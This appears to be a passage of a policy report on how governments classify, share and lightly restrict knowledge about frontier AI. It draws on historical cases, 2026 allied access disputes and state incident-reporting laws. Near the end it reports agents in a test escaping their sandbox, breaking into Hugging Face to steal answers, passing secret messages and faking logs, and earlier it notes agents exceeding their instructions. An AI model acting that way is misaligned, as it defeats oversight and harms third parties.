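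### What the ban achieved and what it cost

The best argument for the ban is that Fuchs went on spying after he returned to Britain in 1946. If the exchange had continued, he could have passed on American improvements to the bomb for another three years. Congress was right that an ally's staff could be a danger, although it did not know which of them were dangerous. But Fuchs had given away the most valuable secrets before the Act existed, and Americans at Los Alamos had also spied for Moscow.

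The ban's main harm was duplicated work. Britain was close to bankruptcy, yet it assigned scarce engineers to problems that Americans had already solved. The ban also failed to prevent a separate British programme and may have made it more independent, since the 1949 plan would have kept most production in America. British ministers might have insisted on their own bomb anyway, so nobody can say how much of the programme resulted from the ban. France received far less American help than Britain and still tested a bomb in 1960.

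Secrecy in Washington was partly to blame for the break with Britain, because Congress could not honour promises it did not know about. The 1948 arrangement was fragile because officials had designed it to avoid a vote, whereas Congress had debated the agreement that lasted and written it into law.

### How governments share secrets

Two governments that want to exchange classified information normally start with a general security agreement. Each promises to protect the other's secrets about as strictly as its own, to show them only to people who have clearances and need to see them, and to report any loss. Each investigates its own staff for clearances, and the other accepts the result. Officials still decide case by case what to share, because the agreement does not oblige either government to hand anything over. American officials mark a document with the countries that may read it.

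A government that shares a secret it produced still controls who else may receive it. Suppose the NSA tests an unreleased model, classifies the results and shares them with Britain. A cleared British official could use them to protect British networks, but she would need American permission to pass them to France or Japan, publish them, or discuss them with the company that made the model. The same rule applies to information that Britain sends to Washington.

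Sharing nuclear information with allies requires a special agreement under the Atomic Energy Act, which the president must send to Congress, while sharing AI test results requires only an ordinary agreement. The model itself belongs to a company and is usually not classified, so the company can give a foreign government access unless an export control forbids it or American officials persuade the company not to.

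Signals intelligence shows how well this system can work. In March 1946, while Congress was drafting the atomic ban, American and British codebreakers secretly agreed to share most of what they intercepted. Canada, Australia and New Zealand joined later. The partnership survived the Fuchs case and still links the NSA with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The NSA, which runs the classified AI tests, therefore already has a trusted way to send the results to Britain.

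### Allied access to American models in 2026

The White House has not published its framework, so the best evidence of whether companies may share models with foreign governments is what officials did during the year.

The June export control on Anthropic's models made no exception for allies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the directive as covering "any foreign national", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that some "trusted" American firms were the first to regain access, two weeks later. Foreign customers had to wait until officials lifted the control on June 30.

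Britain has the most access of any ally, through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. On July 8 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI had received recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI has no legal right to these models.

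That became a problem on September 1, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this had never happened before with an Anthropic model. On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

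The official added that this had been American policy "with every new frontier model". This claim is hard to reconcile with Narayan's evidence in July, unless the Americans had previously gone first but still left AISI time to test before release.

The White House soon changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits Narayan's lobbying. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts 17 days before access returned, which is the time between the first press report of the request and the report of its reversal. For Mythos 5.1 the gap was at least 40 days. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Telegraph was first to report the reversal, and that neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented on it.

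A short American head start is defensible. If a new model can break into government networks, American officials will want to fix theirs before more people can use it. But British networks may have the same flaws, and AISI could help find them. The risk of a leak is also smaller than it was at Los Alamos. Fuchs helped design the bomb, whereas an outside tester usually sends questions to a model on the company's servers without holding its weights.

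In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI safety. Such a power would stop companies from withholding models for their own convenience. It would not override an American export control, and a company that could not comply with both laws might keep its product out of Britain.

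The European Union already has a law of this kind. Its AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them, and its powers are public. RUSI contrasts this with the secret American threshold, but notes that companies are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. A tester without power over a company may get access to its models more easily, as long as Washington does not object.

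### What the institutes still share

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. The clearest public evidence of sharing among them is that several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for testing models, which lets them compare methods without exchanging secrets.

CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and they also have a memorandum under which they share research and model testing, according to Transformer. It is much less clear whether they exchange results on unreleased American models. The NSA could send its own results to GCHQ, but neither government has said whether this happens.

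AISI has useful results to offer in return. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their summer models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately, since officials had told it to stop publishing. Even so, Britain's skill at testing could show Washington what it would gain from an exchange, as Britain's hydrogen bomb did in 1957.

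AISI also publishes findings about American models. In late July it ran 122 cyber tests, mostly to measure what agents could do with some safeguards switched off, and recorded 19 actions that went beyond the agents' instructions. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, eWeek reports. Americans therefore learned from a British agency the kind of findings their own agency had stopped sharing with the public.

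### The argument that classification helps allies

Supporters of classification can argue that secrecy makes sharing easier. An official who would never publish the details of a dangerous flaw might send them to a foreign agency that is bound to protect them. The signals intelligence partnership and the 1958 agreement support this argument, and both involved secrets far more sensitive than most AI test results.

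There is little public evidence that it has worked this way for AI. The June directive treated Britain like any other foreign country, despite decades of intelligence sharing. A better test would be whether the NSA told GCHQ about the cryptographic weaknesses that American companies found over the summer. Britain's cyber agency supported the move to new encryption in December, but that does not show when it learned of the weaknesses or how much it knew about them.

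A classified channel would also reach fewer people. Many countries with AI institutes are outside the five-nation intelligence partnership, and even in Britain the results might go to GCHQ and not to AISI, which tests models for safety. AISI does cooperate with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director last year, according to Transformer. But AISI staff who read classified American results might then need permission to publish similar findings of their own.

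### The argument that it drives them away

The June suspension alarmed allies. The European Commission said the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* (Martindale, 2026) described similar worries among Canadian leaders. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over losing access. European leaders met Trump and AI executives at the G7 summit in France that month, but RUSI says the meeting was inconclusive and did not cover the directive.

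Plans for home-grown AI were advancing at the same time. The European Commission announced a package to support European AI and its computing infrastructure. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems and Babcock said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) adds that French and German intelligence agencies now work with European companies. Such projects take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the suspension probably strengthened existing plans.

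It is also unlikely that any of them will match the best American models. Attlee's government could build a bomb with a few thousand people and its own reactors, but a European frontier model would need huge numbers of chips, most of them designed by American companies. RUSI itself questions whether the plans will lead to real independence.

Open models are a much cheaper alternative, and many of the best are Chinese. The AI Security Institute found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. An ally that loses access to American models can therefore switch to a slightly worse open model within days, while Britain needed nearly six years to replace what it lost in 1946. This makes a long American ban less useful as protection, and makes it more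 likely that American companies will lose customers and Washington will lose influence.

So far the second claim has better evidence than the first, though most of it is announcements. A brief delay probably won't drive Britain away, especially now that the White House has reversed it, but repeated surprises might. RUSI recommends shared, published rules on who gets access, when and for how long, with room for some classified details. The two governments could agree on a fixed American head start of, say, two weeks, and tell their legislatures about it. Classified results could go to GCHQ, while AISI kept its own access to the models so that it could still publish what its testers found themselves.

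## Controls that stop short of classification

Governments can restrict knowledge about AI without classifying it. Officials can ask authors to withhold parts of a paper, mark records as sensitive, require export licences, or collect reports from companies in confidence. None of these controls normally requires a security clearance. Supporters think they give a country most of the security that classification offers, with less harm to science. Critics reply that officials can apply them more broadly, because the rules that limit classification do not cover them.

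### NSDD-189 and university research

In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell, studied the problem in 1982 and found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

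In September 1985, President Reagan issued the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, usually called NSDD-189. The directive covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. An agency that wants to keep such research secret has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. If the agency leaves the work unclassified, it may not restrict how scientists conduct or report the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

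If an agency funds a university team to study how AI agents find software flaws, officials can classify the project and require clearances. Otherwise, they must leave the team free to publish and cannot later demand a veto over the paper.

*Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 article in Physics Today, welcomed the directive as a milestone after years of dispute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, was warier about the directive's exception for statutes. The memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed that exception and did not mention the value of openness.

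Congress later used its power to make such exceptions. According to COGR, an association of research universities, Congress moved all satellites, including research satellites and related data, from the Commerce Department's export rules to the State Department's much stricter rules for weapons, effective in 1999. University scientists had to seek licences or avoid working with foreign students on instruments to study space, until the State Department partly relaxed the rules in 2002. Some federal contracts also continued to restrict unclassified research. The Defense Department eventually reminded its staff of the policy in a memorandum that appears in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

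NSDD-189 would protect an academic who studies AI with a federal grant. It doesn't cover most frontier research, because its definition of fundamental research excludes a company's proprietary work. A president could also replace it without asking Congress.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

After the 1978 secrecy orders on cipher inventions backfired, the NSA asked academics to help design a milder system. The American Council on Education set up a study group, co-chaired by Werner Baum, the chancellor who had protested against George Davida's secrecy order. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. If the author disagreed, a five-member committee, with three members chosen from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees, would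 advise both sides. The author could still publish, regardless of the committee's advice. Davida, a member of the study group, dissented.

Many cryptographers took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The agency saw new ideas early while the field grew quickly in the open.

A harder test came in 1989, when Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of its cryptographers, describing two fast ciphers he had designed. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But outside reviewers already had the paper, and one of them passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties activist. The NSA had no influence over Gilmore, and he posted the paper on the internet. Merkle published the ciphers himself soon afterwards.

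AI companies that sell to the government would probably comply with most requests, as Xerox did. Having their papers reviewed would disrupt them less than the NSA's 2026 request to pause whole lines of research, because the work could continue. But reviewers could not cover the whole field. A single large AI conference now receives more than 20,000 submissions a year, and authors often post papers online before review. A voluntary system would have to focus on a narrow subject such as codebreaking, where a few specialists can recognise a dangerous result.

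### The H5N1 bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams with funding from the US National Institutes of Health altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The researchers wanted to know whether it could start a pandemic and which mutations health officials should watch for.

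In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the main findings but leave out the methods and the exact mutations. The board had no power to order this. The editors were willing to consider the omissions if the government found a way to give the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

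Nobody found a practical way to share the withheld mutations only with flu experts who had good reasons to see them. Those experts worked in many countries, and someone would have had to vet them all. Export rules exempt published research, but details left out of a paper could lose the exemption, so sending them abroad might require a licence.

In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American board met again in March to consider revised versions. Fouchier had made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the board heard new evidence that knowing the mutations could help health officials track the virus. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had designed the meeting to produce that result. The Dutch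 government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his final version to *Science*, and both papers had appeared by June.

No known attack has used the published details, but this is weak evidence that redaction was unnecessary, since few people have the skill to repeat the experiments. Redaction might not have worked anyway, because Fouchier had described his results at a conference in September 2011 and drafts had circulated among colleagues.

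An AI company could redact in the same way, by publishing evidence that a training recipe produces models skilled at hacking without publishing the recipe. This would warn other developers and the public, but outside safety researchers would still need a secure way to examine the recipe. The flu dispute lasted long enough for an AI company to release a new model or two, so someone would have to set up that access before the first urgent case.

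### Controlled unclassified information

Agencies also mark some unclassified records as sensitive. By 2010 they were using more than 100 labels, such as "For Official Use Only", with no common rules. That year President Obama ordered agencies to replace these labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information (CUI). An agency can use the CUI marking only where a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits it to protect the information. The National Archives publishes the categories. People need a lawful government purpose to see CUI, but they don't need a security clearance.

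The controlled unclassified information (CUI) system covers information that the government holds or that someone produces on its behalf. A defence contractor that handles CUI generally has to meet 110 security requirements, including encryption and access logs. The marking carries no criminal penalty of its own and does not by itself exempt a record from freedom of information requests.

An earlier attempt shows why the published categories matter. In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, issued a policy on "sensitive" unclassified information, including economic, industrial and agricultural information whose disclosure might harm government interests. Intelligence officials had also been visiting commercial database companies to ask about foreign users and possible limits on access, although the databases mostly held published material. Librarians, companies and members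 of Congress protested. The White House withdrew the policy in March 1987, and Congress made a civilian agency responsible for the security of most unclassified federal computers.

Two nuclear categories are stricter because Congress wrote them into the Atomic Energy Act and attached penalties. Safeguards Information covers the details of how nuclear power stations and other licensed sites protect themselves against attack, and its rules bind private companies. Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information covers the design and security of the government's own nuclear facilities, along with some declassified weapon information. Officials may restrict information in this second category only if its release could significantly increase the likelihood of illegal bomb-making, theft or sabotage, and they must apply the minimum restrictions necessary. The Department of Energy proposed its first rules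 for this category in 1983 and narrowed them after universities and librarians objected that they were too broad.

CUI would suit the results of government tests on AI models. An agency could mark a report on a software flaw as CUI and send it to the companies that have to fix it, without waiting for clearances. A company could still publish research done with its own money. Congress could also pass a law modelled on Safeguards Information to protect the security plans of data centres that store model weights. Researchers would lose almost nothing, because they do not need those plans for their work.

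### Export controls on weights and knowledge

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the first general American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. A developer would have needed a licence to send the weights to most of the world, but companies based in the United States or one of 18 close partners could mostly move them freely among those places. The rule exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. Foreign customers could still use a model that ran on American servers.

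Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Officials said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with the countries it placed in a lower tier. The control on weights was therefore never tested in practice.

The Commerce Department has since made growing use of "is informed" letters, in which it tells one exporter that particular products now need a licence, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about products for China. The firm also notes that the June 2026 action against Anthropic was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. A company can appeal inside the department, but Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most ordinary court review.

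#### Deemed exports and published research

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. This is called a deemed export, and the rule does not apply to permanent residents. If officials controlled the training recipe that doubled a company's research speed, the company might need a licence to explain it to an Indian engineer on a work visa, but not to her colleague with a green card.

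The penalties can be severe even when nothing is classified. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to control drones with plasma. He gave graduate students from China and Iran access to restricted technical data and took some of it to China. In 2008 a jury convicted him under the arms export law, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. NSDD-189 did not protect him, because the project was military development controlled by statute.

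The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt published information and fundamental research, including papers that authors send to foreign reviewers for publication. The company could therefore publish its recipe without a licence, even though it might need one to tell a single engineer. As a result, the control works best on knowledge that its owner already wants to keep secret. Officials could try to remove the exemption for dangerous AI methods, but they would face the same free speech objections that were raised against encryption rules in the 1990s.

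The exemption protects most university AI research as long as the researchers accept no limits on publishing. A team that agreed to keep a company's method confidential could lose the exemption, and might then have to exclude some of its students.

### Confidential reports to California and New York

State laws in California and New York require AI companies to give the government information, and then limit who else can see it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March and that the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and both put the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

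#### Internal use and incidents

These large developers must tell the state about models they use only in-house. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use, normally every three months. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through an unsupervised cyberattack or a model that escapes control. California lets developers set a different reasonable schedule, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state to agree to it.

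Neither law requires a measurement of how much AI speeds up research. The company that doubled its research speed would have to send a summary of any assessment it made of the resulting catastrophic risk, but the summary might not include the size of the speedup.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The laws define four kinds of incident in the same words. Two are the theft or alteration of model weights and the loss of control of a model, when either results in death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

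#### Who sees the reports

California companies submit incident reports and summaries on internal use through a secure portal on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. Only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries. The law's text on Counsel Stack lets officials pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. That provision does not mention the summaries. Both kinds of document are exempt from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive redacted copies.

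New York's reports will go to DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT may share both incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. This is a better rule because a warning about an unreleased model is of little use to an office that cannot act on it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York pass confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators.

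#### What the public sees

Each large developer must publish a safety framework, which must cover how it manages risks from internal use, and a summary of its risk assessments for each new model it releases. Companies may redact these documents, but they generally have to explain the redactions and must keep the full text for five years. California and New York will also publish anonymised incident totals each year, starting in 2027 and 2028 respectively. By contrast, the Congressional Research Service found that the earlier federal testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

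Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike New York's law, California's also protects company whistleblowers. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this protection does not extend to outside firms that evaluate models.

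#### The Hugging Face test

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face exposed a serious gap in incident reporting. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills with some safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from their test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part. In August, an official from California's emergency office told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

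Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The agents had not injured anyone, so only the category for deceptive models could apply. When they wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Outside investigators later found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so deception now looks much easier to prove. It is still debatable whether the incident showed the materially higher risk of catastrophe that the law requires. Officials would need the findings of a detailed investigation to settle that, and a report should help them get such information.

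Even a mandatory report would have contained little more than the date and a short description. The public learned more because OpenAI disclosed the break-in and let investigators in, although the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had responded properly. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

OpenAI has since asked California to require monitoring of models during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he vetoed in 2024 (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says California also needs to prepare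 for AI that fully automates AI research. New York could act sooner than most because its office can add reporting requirements without a new law.

### How the controls compare

| Control | What is restricted | Who decides | Appeal | What outsiders still learn | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSDD-189 | Federally funded research, if classified | Funding agency | Classification appeals, for people with access | All unclassified results | Private funding |
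| Voluntary paper review | Papers or passages the NSA objects to | Author or employer | Advisory committee | Whatever the author publishes | Refusal, or a leaked draft |
| Redaction on expert advice | Methods and data | Journals and authors | The advisers can reconsider | The main finding | Publication elsewhere |
| CUI | Government records and contract work | Agency staff | Inside the agency, for people with access | Records that agencies release on request | Independent research |
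| Nuclear CUI | Facility and security details | Department of Energy or nuclear regulator | Varies, including some review in court | Basic science and general safety findings | Leaks |
| Export controls | Transfers abroad or to foreign nationals | Commerce or State Department | Mostly inside the department | Anything the owner lawfully publishes | Publication, or theft |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Public access to reports | Company first, then the state | Court, if the state seeks a penalty | Frameworks, model summaries and yearly totals | An incident below the threshold |

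### Whether lighter controls are enough

Lighter controls can provide much of the benefit of classification when the person with the dangerous knowledge wants to cooperate. If a company agrees to keep a codebreaking method on a few secure machines, classifying the method adds little protection. It could even make things worse by excluding a foreign engineer who knows how to fix the affected software.

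Export controls do much less against theft, because thieves bypass the licensing process. But a government could require many of the safeguards that come with classification, such as background checks, without classifying anything, as it does at nuclear power stations. The government would have to decide which systems need protection, but it wouldn't have to decide which ideas the public may discuss, and researchers could still publish their general findings.

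Lighter controls are not always less disruptive to research, either. A strict rule on deemed exports could remove almost as many foreign researchers from a project as a clearance requirement would. Redaction does little harm only if the people who need the missing details can get them, and the advisers in the flu case never managed to arrange that access.

### Whether vague categories spread

An official who classifies a document needs written authority, a listed category and a reason to expect damage, and normally has to set an expiry date. Officials who use lighter controls often face fewer limits. The 1986 policy extended to commercial databases of published material. By 2010, agencies had invented more than 100 labels. In January 1982 Bobby Ray Inman, the CIA's deputy director and a former head of the NSA, suggested extending reviews like those for cryptography to other fields, including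 lasers and crop forecasts.

Officials have overclassified information despite the limits on classification, and lighter controls have sometimes been easier to reverse. The White House dropped the 1986 policy within five months, and the flu advisers changed their recommendation after about three months. In both cases, outsiders knew enough about the restriction to argue against it.

The objection is therefore strongest against export-control letters, which combine vague criteria with heavy penalties and little court review. Congress could make such a letter expire after 90 days unless the department published its legal basis and a general reason for it. Officials could still act overnight in an emergency.
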